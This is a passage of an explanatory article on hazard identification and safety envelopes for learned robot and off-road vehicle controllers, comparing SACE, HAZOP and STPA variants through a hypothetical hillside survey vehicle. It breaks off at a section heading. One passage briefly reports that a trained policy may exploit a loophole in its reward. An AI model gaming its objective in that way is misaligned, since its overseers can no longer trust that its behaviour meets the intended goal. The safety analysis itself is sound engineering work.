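# Safety envelopes and hazard specification for learned robot controllers on rough terrain

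## Learned controllers, rough terrain and the basic terms of safety

Legged robots, off-road vehicles and field machines increasingly run on learned controllers, which are control programs that get their behaviour from training. A learned controller is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motion commands. Engineers choose the network's inputs, the commands it may issue and what the training rewards, and an optimisation procedure determines the rest. Learned controllers can cross ground that earlier hand-written programs handled badly, but a reviewer cannot find a line of code that gives the rule for crossing a particular obstacle, such as a wet log.

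Safety engineers usually write down which situations can lead to harm and then set limits that keep the machine out of them. These limits define a safety envelope, the set of machine states, commands and ground conditions within which someone claims that operation is acceptably safe. Both tasks are harder for a learned controller on rough ground. Engineers have no advance survey of the ground and did not write the controller's behaviour themselves, so they have to find out by experiment how the machine acts near its limits.

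### How training works

A real robot would probably break before it learned by trial and error, so most training happens in simulation. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The network outputs an action, the simulator computes what follows, a formula gives the outcome a score called the reward, and the optimiser adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. The trained mapping from observations to actions is called a policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

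Walking robots use small learned networks. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) report that these networks have fewer than 10 million parameters and are trained on thousands of hours of simulated experience. The network typically sends target joint positions about 50 to 200 times a second, and motor controllers running at a higher rate convert them into torques.

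*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the full training recipe for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Simulated copies of the robot receive random velocity commands on randomly generated slopes, steps and stairs. The main reward is 1 when the robot reaches the commanded speed in the commanded direction, and otherwise exp(−(v_des·v − |v_des|)²), where v_des is the commanded velocity and v the actual one. At a command of 1 m/s, a robot moving at half that speed in the commanded direction receives about 0.78 and a robot standing still about 0.37. Smaller terms penalize tilting, slipping feet, knee collisions and violent joint motion. An episode ends when the body hits the ground or tilts too far, or when the commanded torque exceeds the motors' limits. The team tuned the terms by watching how the simulated robot moved.

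*TADPO* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy for an off-road vehicle with a reward of the same type. The reward gives points for progress towards waypoints and a bonus for arriving, and it subtracts points for collisions, damage and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

Such a formula is the closest thing to a safety requirement in the training process, but it is a weak one. Even with a collision penalty, the best-scoring policy may still include some collisions if the reward for the progress gained exceeds the penalty. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) note in *One Filter to Deploy Them All* that even a large penalty provides no formal guarantee, and that safety can degrade on the real robot because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use.

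The standard defence against distribution shift is domain randomisation: engineers vary the simulated physics between episodes in the hope that the real world falls somewhere inside the range. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), 4,096 simulated quadrupeds ran at once on one graphics card. The coefficient of friction under their feet ranged from 0.4 to 1.1, their body mass varied, and the terrain became higher and rougher during training. These ranges matter for safety because they roughly show which conditions the controller has practised in. A slick clay bank with a friction coefficient of 0.2, for example, lies outside them. However, according to Frey and colleagues, wide ranges make the policy an average solution that does not fully suit any particular robot or place.

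Sensor errors need the same treatment. Miki and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy that received the exact terrain, friction and disturbances from the simulator, and then a "student" policy that learned to copy the teacher's actions from the readings a real robot would have. They deliberately corrupted the student's terrain map: it had ordinary noise in 60% of episodes, large offsets in 30%, and so much noise that it was useless in 10%. They then ran the student on the real robot without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

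Problems in transferring from simulation to reality are hard to foresee. The same team found that the risers on their first simulated stairs were not quite vertical, and training produced a gait that relied on the slanted edges and transferred poorly to the real robot. They rebuilt the stairs from boxes. In *HuMBLE* (2026), the policy made the ankles of a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot much too stiff. In response, the researchers added random bumps to the simulated ground, at a grid spacing of 0.1 m, starting halfway through the teacher's training. The ankle fault was found on hardware, which is a reason for caution about faults that no trial has yet triggered.

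Some conditions have no adequate simulation. Frey and colleagues name feet tangled in vegetation and ground that deforms under load, both common on hillsides. Yang (2024), in *Agile Legged Robots through Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, trained the upper layer of a quadruped's controller on less than 60 minutes of real-world human demonstration because the softness and contact properties of off-road ground are difficult to recreate in a simulator.

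*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a different workaround for road and track vehicles. The trained policy drives a virtual vehicle, and a separate alignment step keeps the real vehicle close to it, because changes in tyres, road friction or weather typically degrade sim-to-real transfer. The paper does not apply the method off-road.

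### Learned perception with a programmed planner

Many off-road machines use learning but don't have a learned controller in the sense above. A trained model estimates traversability, which is whether a given machine can cross a given piece of ground and at what risk. A conventional planner uses these scores to choose a path, and a hand-written program generates the motion commands.

*High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmed planner for a fast off-road vehicle. The planner uses model predictive control, which means it repeatedly predicts the outcomes of many candidate manoeuvres with a physics model of the vehicle, scores them and applies the best. An explicit constraint protects against rollover. It is based on how much more energy it would take to bring the centre of mass directly above the line between two wheels, beyond which the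 vehicle would tip over. A reviewer can read that constraint, check its derivation and dispute the threshold. The physics model may be wrong for the ground in question, but its assumptions are stated. A trained driving policy may well avoid rollovers more often, but a reviewer cannot inspect it in the same way.

Yang explains why engineers accept this. Programmed optimal control tracks a desired motion precisely, but it can plan only a few steps ahead in the time available and performs poorly where good footholds are scarce. Trained policies use perception data directly and produce more varied behaviour, but they tend to overfit to the simulator.

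In practice, robots combine programmed and learned control. In Wu and colleagues' vehicle, a programmed planner sets widely spaced waypoints, and a trained policy picks the forward speed and turning rate from a camera image. Lin and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for quadrupeds, in which a planner, learned or programmed, sends speed and turning commands to a walking policy. One can therefore infer little about a machine's safety from a claim that it "uses AI" without knowing which layer was trained.

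### What learned controllers do outdoors

In 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues used a policy trained in simulation to control a real quadruped on flat ground, and *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) extended the approach to rough terrain without using visual input. Miki and colleagues added terrain perception in 2022, and their robot completed a 2.2 km Alpine hiking loop in 78 minutes without falling, stopping only to have a detached shoe fixed and its batteries changed.

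By 2026 the machines are faster, and some are much heavier. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a quadruped over 0.34 km of forest trail with fallen trees, exposed roots and slippery leaves. One policy switched between trotting and bounding according to the terrain and the commanded speed. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) drove a real vehicle at up to 33.6 km/h on a test track with hairpin bends, obstacles and off-road sections. The policy was again trained in simulation.

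Wu and colleagues tested a 2-ton vehicle that is, to their knowledge, the first full-scale off-road vehicle to run on a policy trained with reinforcement learning. It completed an 800 m course at an average of 3.41 m/s. On a 120 m stretch with randomly placed traffic barrels, it covered 71% of the distance on average over 12 runs. The test was fairly easy because the barrels resembled those in the simulator, yet the vehicle often failed to reach the end. Twelve runs are also far too few to show how often failures occur if they happen only about once in a thousand runs.

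Legged robots do a narrower range of work commercially than in demonstrations. Frey and colleagues list the main commercial uses of quadrupeds as inspecting offshore platforms, mines and power facilities, and delivering parcels through a combination of remote operation and some autonomy. In farming and forestry, most deployments are still research projects because open country lacks radio coverage and landmarks and keeps changing. Frey and colleagues also describe verifying and certifying the safety of legged controllers as an open problem, with a substantial gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can guarantee.

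### What makes terrain unstructured

Unstructured terrain is ground that nobody built or prepared for the robot, and whose shape, firmness and grip are only partly known beforehand. Uncertainty about each of these properties causes different problems.

Sensors measure the shape of terrain better than its other properties, but they still miss a lot. Leaves cover holes, and the far side of a ridge or log is out of view, which is a particular problem when walking uphill. Miki and colleagues used a map with a single height for each point of ground, so overhanging branches appeared as tall obstacles.

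Firmness is harder to sense, because a depth sensor measures where a surface is but not directly whether it will bear a load. Tall grass, a bramble thicket and a boulder can produce similar shapes in the sensor data. The team tested this with a block of foam that appeared solid in the data. The robot prepared to step on it, the foot sank, and the controller corrected its estimate of the ground height after contact. A quadruped can often learn by touch safely, but by the time a wheeled vehicle detects a ditch under bracken this way, a wheel is already in it.

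Weather changes how well tyres grip the ground, but a map does not show this. A tyre that grips a track in the morning may slip on it after rain, so a trained policy has to infer the change in grip from how the robot responds or how the ground looks.

Baxter and colleagues observe that rugged ground has no clear boundary between the surface and obstacles, as with deep wheel ruts, and that avoiding obstacles is therefore not enough for safety. A vehicle can roll over if it takes a bend too fast on ground with enough grip to stop it sliding. It can also roll after driving one wheel into a bank, or after passing quickly between slopes that lean in opposite directions.

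### An example vehicle and the basic terms

A hypothetical four-wheeled survey vehicle illustrates the basic terms. It has a trained driving policy and works on a wooded hillside that is open to walkers. Its top speed is 3 m/s, about jogging pace. Its track width, the distance between the left and right wheels, is 1.2 m, and its centre of mass is 0.7 m above the ground. These two dimensions largely determine how steep a side slope the vehicle can stand on without tipping.

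A quadruped surveying the same hillside needs constant control of its legs to stay upright, so cutting the power in mid-stride makes it fall. The vehicle can brake and wait for help on most ground. Switching off when in doubt is therefore a reasonable rule for the vehicle but a bad one for the quadruped.

*Harm* is injury to people or damage to property, the surroundings or the machine. A *hazard* is a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle tilted close to its tipping point above a person on a path. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The same tilt carries less risk on a closed site than on a public path, although the hazard to the vehicle is the same.

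The safety envelope of the survey vehicle might require speeds of at most 2 m/s, side slopes no steeper than a stated angle, firm ground and no person within a stated distance. Its *operating domain* is the part of the envelope that describes the surroundings (terrain, weather, light and people present). The speed limit is not part of the operating domain because the vehicle can control its speed, unlike its surroundings. A *margin* is the distance between a permitted limit and the point at which engineers expect failure. For side slopes, it is the difference between the steepest permitted angle and the angle at which they expect the vehicle to tip. An envelope is still a claim, and its reliability depends on the evidence that its limits are correct.

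Failures on the hillside have two kinds of cause, which call for different remedies. One is that a part breaks or malfunctions. In the trials of Kang and colleagues, the robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, gave unreliable readings and sometimes shut down because of impacts that were often above 10 g, until the team fitted a vibration absorber. In another trial, a leg fractured while the robot was walking. The policy had not encountered this in training, but it shifted torque between its outputs and kept the robot balanced. Engineers know how to deal with such failures by strengthening parts, monitoring them, or adding spares.

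A part can also work exactly as its maker intended and still be inadequate for the conditions. Suppose a lidar correctly measures the distance to the top of a bramble thicket, and a policy treats the thicket as ground because of its training. Neither the lidar nor the computer running the policy is faulty, but the vehicle may tip into the hollow underneath. Repairs would not help, and a spare lidar of the same type would help little because it would also measure the distance to the top of the thicket. The remedies are a sensor that can tell stems from soil, training that covers the case, a lower speed, or an operating domain that excludes thickets.

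## How hazards are identified before deployment

Engineers can set a limit against a hazard only if someone has thought of it. For example, a team will list bramble thickets over hollows as excluded terrain only if a member has pictured the vehicle driving into one. Safety engineers therefore use structured methods in which a team goes through a machine's decisions, functions or commands one at a time and asks how each could lead to harm. Whether the team starts from decisions, functions or commands largely determines which hazards it finds.

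### Starting from the machine's decisions

In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) identify hazards by starting from the decisions an autonomous machine makes. They reason that complex environments produce situations nobody planned for. A human operator handles these on a conventional machine, but an autonomous machine has to choose a safe action itself. Hazard identification is the second of the guidance's eight stages, after engineers have described the operating domain and the tasks. The July 2026 version mainly revised the verification stage, so the hazard method is largely the one the University of York group published in 2022. It covers only the hazards of autonomous operation, so a hazard such as a burst brake line needs a conventional analysis alongside it.

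The team takes one task, defines where it starts and ends, and breaks it into steps. At "understanding points", the machine needs a fact about its surroundings, which the team writes as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is in the planned path. At "decision points", the machine must choose what to do, such as whether to slow down. The team also notes where the machine interacts with its surroundings, including things unrelated to the task, such as the type of terrain or a passer-by.

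For each decision point, the team then lists the actual state of the surroundings, the state the machine's software registers, and the options available to the machine. The team works out the outcome of each combination and marks the hazardous ones.

The guidance uses the example of an indoor robot with an object in its path. The robot can continue at the same speed, continue more slowly, change path, or stop and wait. If the robot has detected the object, continuing leads to a collision, which is less severe at the lower speed. Changing path is safe, and stopping may obstruct others. If the robot has not detected the object, it cannot change path to avoid it, and the other outcomes stay the same. The team can also grade the severity of each outcome. A collision that bruises an adult may break a small child's bones, and a wet floor may make the robot hit harder than expected.

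The result is a list of hazardous scenarios. Each one combines a task, a state of the surroundings and a decision that together can end in harm. Hawkins and colleagues give it this general form:

> *operating scenario* + *relevant environment state(s)* AND *decision*

In one hazardous scenario, the indoor robot is following a planned path that is blocked by a static object, and it keeps the same speed and direction.

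Belief appears in the working table but not in this form. Hawkins and colleagues class belief states as "merely hypothesised causes of a failure". The robot hits the object because the object is there and the robot keeps going, whether it failed to register the object or registered it and chose badly. In their insulin pump example, the pump correctly registers that a patient's blood sugar has risen but keeps the infusion rate unchanged, and the sugar rises to an unsafe level. A scenario written around a mistaken belief would leave this case out. Belief is still worth listing in the table because it prompts the team to consider perception errors and because different causes need different remedies.

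Defining a scenario without reference to what the controller believes also suits learned controllers. A policy that turns a camera image directly into a speed and a turning rate may have no variable for "ditch" that anyone could check, but an observer can still see what is in front of the vehicle and what the vehicle does.

The list of options fits such a policy less well because the policy can output any speed and turning rate within its limits, rather than one of four choices. The team has to replace this continuous range with a few representative decisions, and it may miss a hazardous one in between, such as turning sharply while slowing only slightly.

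### A ditch under grass

Suppose the survey vehicle from the hillside example is driving at 2 m/s to its next survey point, and tall grass covers the ground ahead. A second machine sometimes follows it. The controller must choose how to respond to the grass. The table shows some of the combinations.

| Row | Real state | Belief | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ditch under the grass | Ditch | Continue at 2 m/s | Hazardous: a wheel drops in and the vehicle may roll over |
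| 2 | Ditch under the grass | Ditch | Continue at 0.5 m/s | Hazardous, but probably less severe |
| 3 | Ditch under the grass | Ditch | Drive around it | Safe if the detour is on firm ground and not too steep |
| 4 | Ditch under the grass | Ditch | Stop and wait | Safe on firm, gentle ground with nothing behind |
| 5 | Ditch under the grass | Firm ground | Continue at 2 m/s | Hazardous: same outcome as row 1 |
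| 6 | Ditch under the grass | Firm ground | Continue at 0.5 m/s | Hazardous: same outcome as row 2 |
| 7 | Firm ground, wet downhill slope | Ditch | Brake hard | Hazardous: the wheels may lock and the vehicle slide towards the path below |
| 8 | Firm ground, second machine close behind | Ditch | Brake hard | Hazardous: the second machine may run into it |
| 9 | Firm ground | Ditch | Drive around it | Safe only if the detour is safe |
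| 10 | Firm ground | Firm ground | Continue at 2 m/s | Safe |

Rows 1 and 5 have the same real state, decision and outcome, so they become one hazardous scenario in which the vehicle is driving to its next survey point, a ditch under grass crosses its path, and the vehicle maintains its speed. The remedy for row 1 is a policy that responds properly to ditches it has detected, whereas the remedy for row 5 is better sensing, a lower speed in tall grass, or an operating domain without such grass.

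Rows 7 and 8 are false alarms. Braking downhill takes more grip than a steady descent, so an unnecessary stop can start a slide on a slope the vehicle would otherwise have driven down safely. An analyst who assumes that stopping is always safe will miss both rows. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar case in which a car approaching a roundabout falsely detects a cyclist and stops, and the car behind may hit it. They rate this as less severe than hitting a cyclist, but that ranking may not hold on a hillside, where a sliding vehicle may hit walkers.

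The table grows quickly. Two real states, two beliefs and four decisions make 16 combinations. Adding three steepnesses, wet or dry ground, and the presence or absence of a following machine raises the number to 192, for one decision about one type of ditch. The team has to group similar cases, and for each group it must judge that the differences between cases do not affect safety.

### Turning rows into requirements

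Designers and testers can use a hazardous scenario once it has led to a requirement. To reduce ambiguity, Hawkins and colleagues recommend fixed sentence templates such as "While *in a specific state* the *system* shall *response*". They also want requirements at this stage to describe behaviour visible from outside the machine, with requirements for brakes or sensors following once there is a design. One of their examples is an autonomous excavator that "shall ensure maximum tilting angle is never exceeded", to keep it from toppling while digging on uneven or unstable ground. Testers would need a value for that angle before they could check the requirement.

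For row 5, the hidden ditch, a requirement for the survey vehicle might be:

> While vegetation taller than 0.3 m covers the ground ahead, the vehicle shall drive no faster than 0.5 m/s and, if a front wheel drops by more than 0.15 m, shall stop within a further 0.3 m of travel.

For row 8, the false alarm with a machine behind, it might be:

> While another machine follows within 10 m and no person is in its path, the vehicle shall brake at no more than 1 m/s².

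These illustrative numbers can be used to check whether two requirements are compatible. If the brakes respond after 0.2 s, a vehicle moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.1 m before it starts to slow. At 1 m/s² it then needs v²/2a = 0.125 m to stop. The total is about 0.23 m, within the 0.3 m allowed, so the vehicle can satisfy both requirements. From 2 m/s the total would be 2.4 m, so gentle braking is acceptable only because of the speed limit. The vehicle must also recognise tall grass at least 2.3 m ahead, because slowing from 2 to 0.5 m/s at this rate takes about 1.9 m, plus 0.4 m for the brake delay.

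Testers can check the first requirement by digging a trench, covering it with grass and driving the vehicle at it from several angles. They can check the second by driving the vehicle through tall grass on firm ground, with a machine following, and recording the deceleration at every stop. Neither test requires interpreting the network. But both requirements have gaps. The first allows a wheel to enter the ditch, and whether 0.3 m is short enough depends on the ditch and the slope. The second sets no limit on false alarms, so a vehicle that stopped gently every few metres would comply.

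### HAZOP and its version for learning-enabled systems

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, about fifty years ago. A team of specialists draws the system as a set of functions, called nodes, with flows of material or data between them. The team combines an attribute of each node, such as a data value, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late". Each combination describes a deviation from what the designers intended, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and possible remedies.

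For the survey vehicle, one flow is the speed command from the driving policy to the wheel motors. With the guide word "no", the team asks what the vehicle does if the command never arrives. On a slope, that depends on whether the brakes hold without power. "More" covers a speed command that is too high, so that the vehicle takes a bend too fast. "Late" covers a braking command that arrives half a second late. At 2 m/s the vehicle travels another metre in that time, which may be enough to put a front wheel over the edge of a ditch.

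HAZOP assumes that problems arise only through deviations from the intended design, as Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. This assumption is hard to apply to a trained policy, because its designers wrote a reward formula and a set of training conditions but did not describe what the policy should do at each patch of grass. A HAZOP team can still list "wrong estimate of the ground" as a deviation, but a diagram of the finished vehicle has no node where the team can examine why training produced that error.

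Their method, called HILLS, adds such nodes. The team analyses the system at three levels:

- The system level contains hardware, software and data flows, much as in plain HAZOP.
- The machine-learning lifecycle level contains development activities, such as collecting and labelling data, choosing training settings and deploying the model.
- The inner level contains the layers of the network, or blocks of layers if the network is large.

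Some guide words get new meanings at the lower levels, where "less", for example, refers to the amount of data. The method also adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for interference by an attacker).

The case study was an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find a dock and then docks. A neural network detects and locates objects in the images, and the vehicle plans its path from the results. At the system level, the team examined the flow of images to the network and found that missing data could cause an erratic trajectory. The suggested remedies included adding a second, acoustic guidance system and keeping the greatest safe distance when uncertain. The team also identified misclassification as a cause of crashes at this level, but found no remedies that addressed why the network misclassified.

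The lower levels supplied possible reasons. People might label images wrongly, an attacker might contaminate the training data, or incomplete data cleaning might leave values in the wrong range. An unsuitable setting in a network layer that condenses the image might also discard information. Qi and colleagues call these "latent hazards" because they cannot directly cause an accident, though most are causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves. Finding them is still useful because it helps engineers choose the right fix, such as correcting labels before training or adding a sonar afterwards.

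The evidence for HILLS is limited to this worked example. The underwater vehicle used deep reinforcement learning to plan its motion, but the published analysis covers only perception, so it omits the component most like a learned controller on rough ground. The paper does not report how many hazards a separate team would have found with plain HAZOP. It also acknowledges that the choice of guide words is subjective and that two experts may describe the same cause with different words, which matters because HILLS traces causes from one level to another by matching guide words.

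### STPA and its version for learned components

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. Nancy Leveson developed it from 2004 onwards because many accidents involve parts that all work as designed but interact badly. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the control structure. This shows each controller, which can be a computer program or a person, along with the commands it sends, the process it controls and the feedback it receives.

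The team next examines every command for four types of unsafe control action, which the University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* sets out as guide phrases. On the survey vehicle, the command to brake gives one example of each:

- Not providing the command causes a hazard: the vehicle does not brake before a ditch.
- Providing it causes a hazard: the vehicle brakes hard on firm ground with another machine close behind.
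- Timing or order causes a hazard: the vehicle brakes after a front wheel has dropped.
- Duration causes a hazard: the vehicle releases the brake while it is resting on the edge.

For each unsafe control action, the team looks for scenarios that could produce it and then derives safety requirements. The feedback shown in the diagram is important at this step. Suppose the vehicle correctly stops at a ditch and reports "obstacle" to a remote operator. The operator's screen shows only grass, so the operator assumes a false alarm and orders the vehicle to continue. This happens without any fault in the equipment, because the feedback does not include the reason for the stop. A table of the vehicle's own decisions could easily omit this cause.

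Most uses of STPA on learning-enabled systems begin after training has finished. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, and only two modelled development as well as operation. All 31 used a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis, so a neural network appeared as a single box.

DeepSTPA extends STPA by adding control loops for the development process and for the layers inside the network. It treats a developer who designs a reward function as a controller and the reward function as a control action, so the team can examine the reward function for errors in the same way as a braking command.

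The case study was automatic emergency braking by a network trained with deep reinforcement learning, so it is closer to a learned driving policy than the underwater study is. The baseline was an earlier STPA of a conventional braking system. Plain STPA readily identifies that the component might not provide the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA traced this failure to wrong training settings and to an incomplete reward function, where a developer has neglected a secondary goal. Within the network, it identified layers that extract too little information from the input and errors in estimating the future reward from an action. According to Qi and colleagues, plain STPA cannot identify the reward and training errors because its diagram omits the activities that produce them.

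That result follows almost directly from the larger diagram, because adding development activities to a control structure produces additional unsafe control actions. The published comparison rates plain STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but the researchers made these ratings themselves and give no counts. They also rate the extended method as more costly and more complex.

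Some of the requirements it produced are difficult to use as safety requirements. For example, "Apply data augmentation techniques", meaning vary the training data artificially, specifies a development step but not how the vehicle must behave, so a developer could comply and still produce a vehicle that brakes late. Such requirements can support a statement about external behaviour, such as a maximum stopping distance, but cannot replace it.

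The development loop includes the design of simulated training scenarios, and the slanted stairs that spoiled the ANYmal robot's gait came from that step. An analyst working through the loop would at least have had a reason to ask whether the simulated stairs matched real ones.

### What the methods catch and miss

All three methods identify the hidden ditch as a hazard. SACE describes it as a combination of real state and decision, HAZOP as a wrong data value, and STPA as a braking command that the vehicle fails to give. Their results differ in less obvious cases.

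A SACE table is good for finding bad decisions by a machine in working order, including false alarms, because the team has to fill in outcomes for both correct and mistaken beliefs. Its weakness is that the column for real states can include only what the team knows about. If nobody on the team knows that badgers dig setts on the hillside, no row will contain a sett, however carefully the team analyses the decisions. SACE's second stage also leaves the search for faults inside the machine to a later stage.

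HAZOP is better suited to missing, late and corrupted signals, and its guide words are easy to apply. It is weaker when each function performs as intended and the harm comes from how the functions interact. STPA covers such interactions and includes people as controllers, but the analysis can become very large. The University of York page cites an STPA of one automated driving function that identified more than 1,000 unique causal factors. A small field-robotics company may not have the staff to assess that many causes, and the few serious ones can be hard to pick out.

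*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit of combining hazard analysis methods and the difficulty of comparing them. The study analysed two robotic arms that hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. It used STPA together with SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer-based systems whose guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. SHARD identified problems of timing, sequence and data, such as motion that starts before the system has confirmed the patient's posture. STPA identified unsafe human actions, such as a radiographer approving a motion plan without reviewing its safety margins.

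The team restricted STPA to actions by the radiographer and the patient to avoid repeating the SHARD results. This split therefore does not show that SHARD misses human error or that STPA misses software faults. The indoor setting and constant supervision also differ greatly from conditions on a hillside.

The finding about requirements is more transferable to other robots. An early requirement gave the robot less than one second to respond to a radiographer's command. After the SHARD analysis, the team specified that the robot must first confirm that the patient is ready and the posture valid, and that the one-second limit starts only after this confirmation. Under the original wording, the robot could meet the requirement by responding quickly to a premature command. A requirement that a field robot restart promptly on an operator's command could have the same flaw.

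### Judging whether a hazard list is complete

Nobody can prove that a hazard list for open country is complete. Hawkins and colleagues say that it is impossible to list every operating scenario for a complex, open environment because there are too many. The practical aim is to be confident that the list leaves out little. They suggest that a qualified person who did not write the list should review it, and that engineers should use simulation to explore further situations, decisions and outcomes. For operating scenarios, they also recommend checking field data to see whether machines have met anything the team did not describe. Simulation helps least with hazards its builders left out, such as the one in row 5 if the simulator has no ditches under grass.

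A controlled experiment suggests that what analysts find depends partly on the technique they use. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups and had them analyse the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The experiment compared STPA with two older techniques: failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the ways a part can fail and works forwards, and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to its causes. STPA led to more distinct safety requirements than either older technique, but it took more time for analysts with little or no experience of it.

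The participants were students, and the experiment counted safety requirements rather than hazards and did not include HAZOP. The techniques might differ less when experienced engineers use them. But the choice of technique affected how many requirements the students found even though they had functional and design documents for each system, and no such documents exist for natural terrain. A team that has used only one technique therefore has some reason to try another before treating its hazard list as complete.

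If two teams search for hazards separately, their lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and the other lists 30, of which 20 are also on the first list. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all hazards, there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 remain unfound. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will list the obvious hazards and overlook the obscure ones, so the true number of missing hazards is likely to be higher. A small overlap between the lists is still a clear sign that the search has not gone far enough.

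A completed table is weak evidence that a hazard analysis was thorough. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports on STPA carried out by language models. In one analysis, all 156 slots for unsafe control actions were filled, and every entry had at least one linked hazard and a constraint with a verification method. The program creates one slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, so these links are complete by construction. When the researchers ran standard STPA with models from five vendors, thoroughness still varied more than threefold. Human teams can also mistake a full table for a thorough analysis, because a controller missing from the diagram has no cells in the table.

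The most direct way to check a hazard list is to compare it with what happens to the robot in use, but for a field robot those results would come after deployment, possibly after somebody had been hurt. Developers may also have retrained the controller several times by then, so the early incidents would involve a policy they no longer use.

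## Why hazards are hard to specify for a trained controller

Hazard analysis is easiest when engineers have a written account of what each component should do, because they can then ask what happens if it does something else. A learned controller comes without such an account. The case against analysing it by classical methods runs as follows:

1. Classical analysis finds hazards by asking how a component could deviate from its specified function.
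2. A learned controller has a reward and a set of training conditions instead of a specified function.
3. Neither the reward nor the training conditions give the correct command for every situation, so analysts have nothing to compare the controller's commands with.
4. Analysts therefore cannot list its deviations in advance.

HAZOP and part of the newer guidance both rely on the assumption in step 1. In a later stage of SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, engineers search a design for "possible deviations from intended behaviour". One example is a passenger shuttle whose cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so that it may drive too close to the footpath. Engineers can find this deviation because the cameras have a stated function, to measure the distance to the footpath.

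STPA is a partial exception. An analyst can ask whether braking would be dangerous in a given situation without knowing what the controller's designers intended. But the analyst also has to explain why the controller would brake there, which for a programmed controller can be found in the control logic. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trained policy spreads this logic across a network. An analyst who applied STPA to it directly would have to consider every combination of state and action at once.

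Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the fullest defence of steps 2 and 3. They examine ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that engineers have completely specified the safety requirements of each software component. A specification can cover infinitely many inputs, but a training set contains only examples, and often few of them are dangerous cases. Training also cannot serve as verification, because it fits the model to those same examples.

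They then estimated what share of the standard's methods would still apply, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If engineers can interpret the software but have no specification, about half of the verification and testing methods still apply. If they have a specification but cannot interpret the network, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification methods do. A learned driving policy usually lacks both a specification and an interpretable structure, a combination they did not score.

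Their analysis concerns networks that learn from labelled examples, such as pedestrian detectors. A reward is somewhat closer to a specification than labelled examples are, because its formula scores any outcome in the simulator, including ones the reward's designers never pictured. But it doesn't specify which command is correct, and training never applies it to situations that the simulator doesn't produce.

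*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) takes a more relaxed view. It accepts that reward errors can cause surprising failures and that a policy may exploit a loophole in its reward, but it argues that engineers can trace such hazards to faults and so treat them under the existing standard. Engineers can do this once somebody has found the fault. The ANYmal team could trace a bad gait to slanted stair risers after watching the robot, but before that, nobody had a reason to list "relies on slanted risers" as a deviation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further, saying that developers should understand all the ways a learned component can contribute to a hazardous event and then reflect them in the training data or the rewards. If the argument is right, developers cannot fully meet that demand.

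### Stating the hazard for the whole machine

Engineers can still specify the hazard without a specification of the controller. A survey vehicle must not topple onto a walker, whether a neural network, a hand-written program or a person is driving it. Toppling is a state of the whole vehicle, and a tilt sensor can measure how close the vehicle is to it.

Senczyszyn and colleagues change much of STPA to suit trained policies but keep its first step, in which the team names the losses and the hazards. A hazard here must be a state of the system that engineers want to prevent, not a component fault or a condition of the surroundings. For a delivery drone in a forest, their hazards include coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a ground vehicle whose cargo, according to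 a HAZOP, could be at substantial risk after about 20 time steps in total inside an unsafe zone. An observer can check that limit using the vehicle's position and a clock.

This reply defeats the broadest form of the argument. Steps 1 to 4 show at most that analysts cannot list the ways a controller will cause a hazard, and it doesn't follow that they cannot list the hazards. A requirement such as a maximum tilt is also a partial specification, the kind of remedy Salay and Czarnecki themselves recommend.

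Engineers who have specified that "the vehicle must not topple" still have to find out which sensor readings lead the policy to topple it, and how bad conditions can get before the vehicle topples.

### Finding the inputs and the limit

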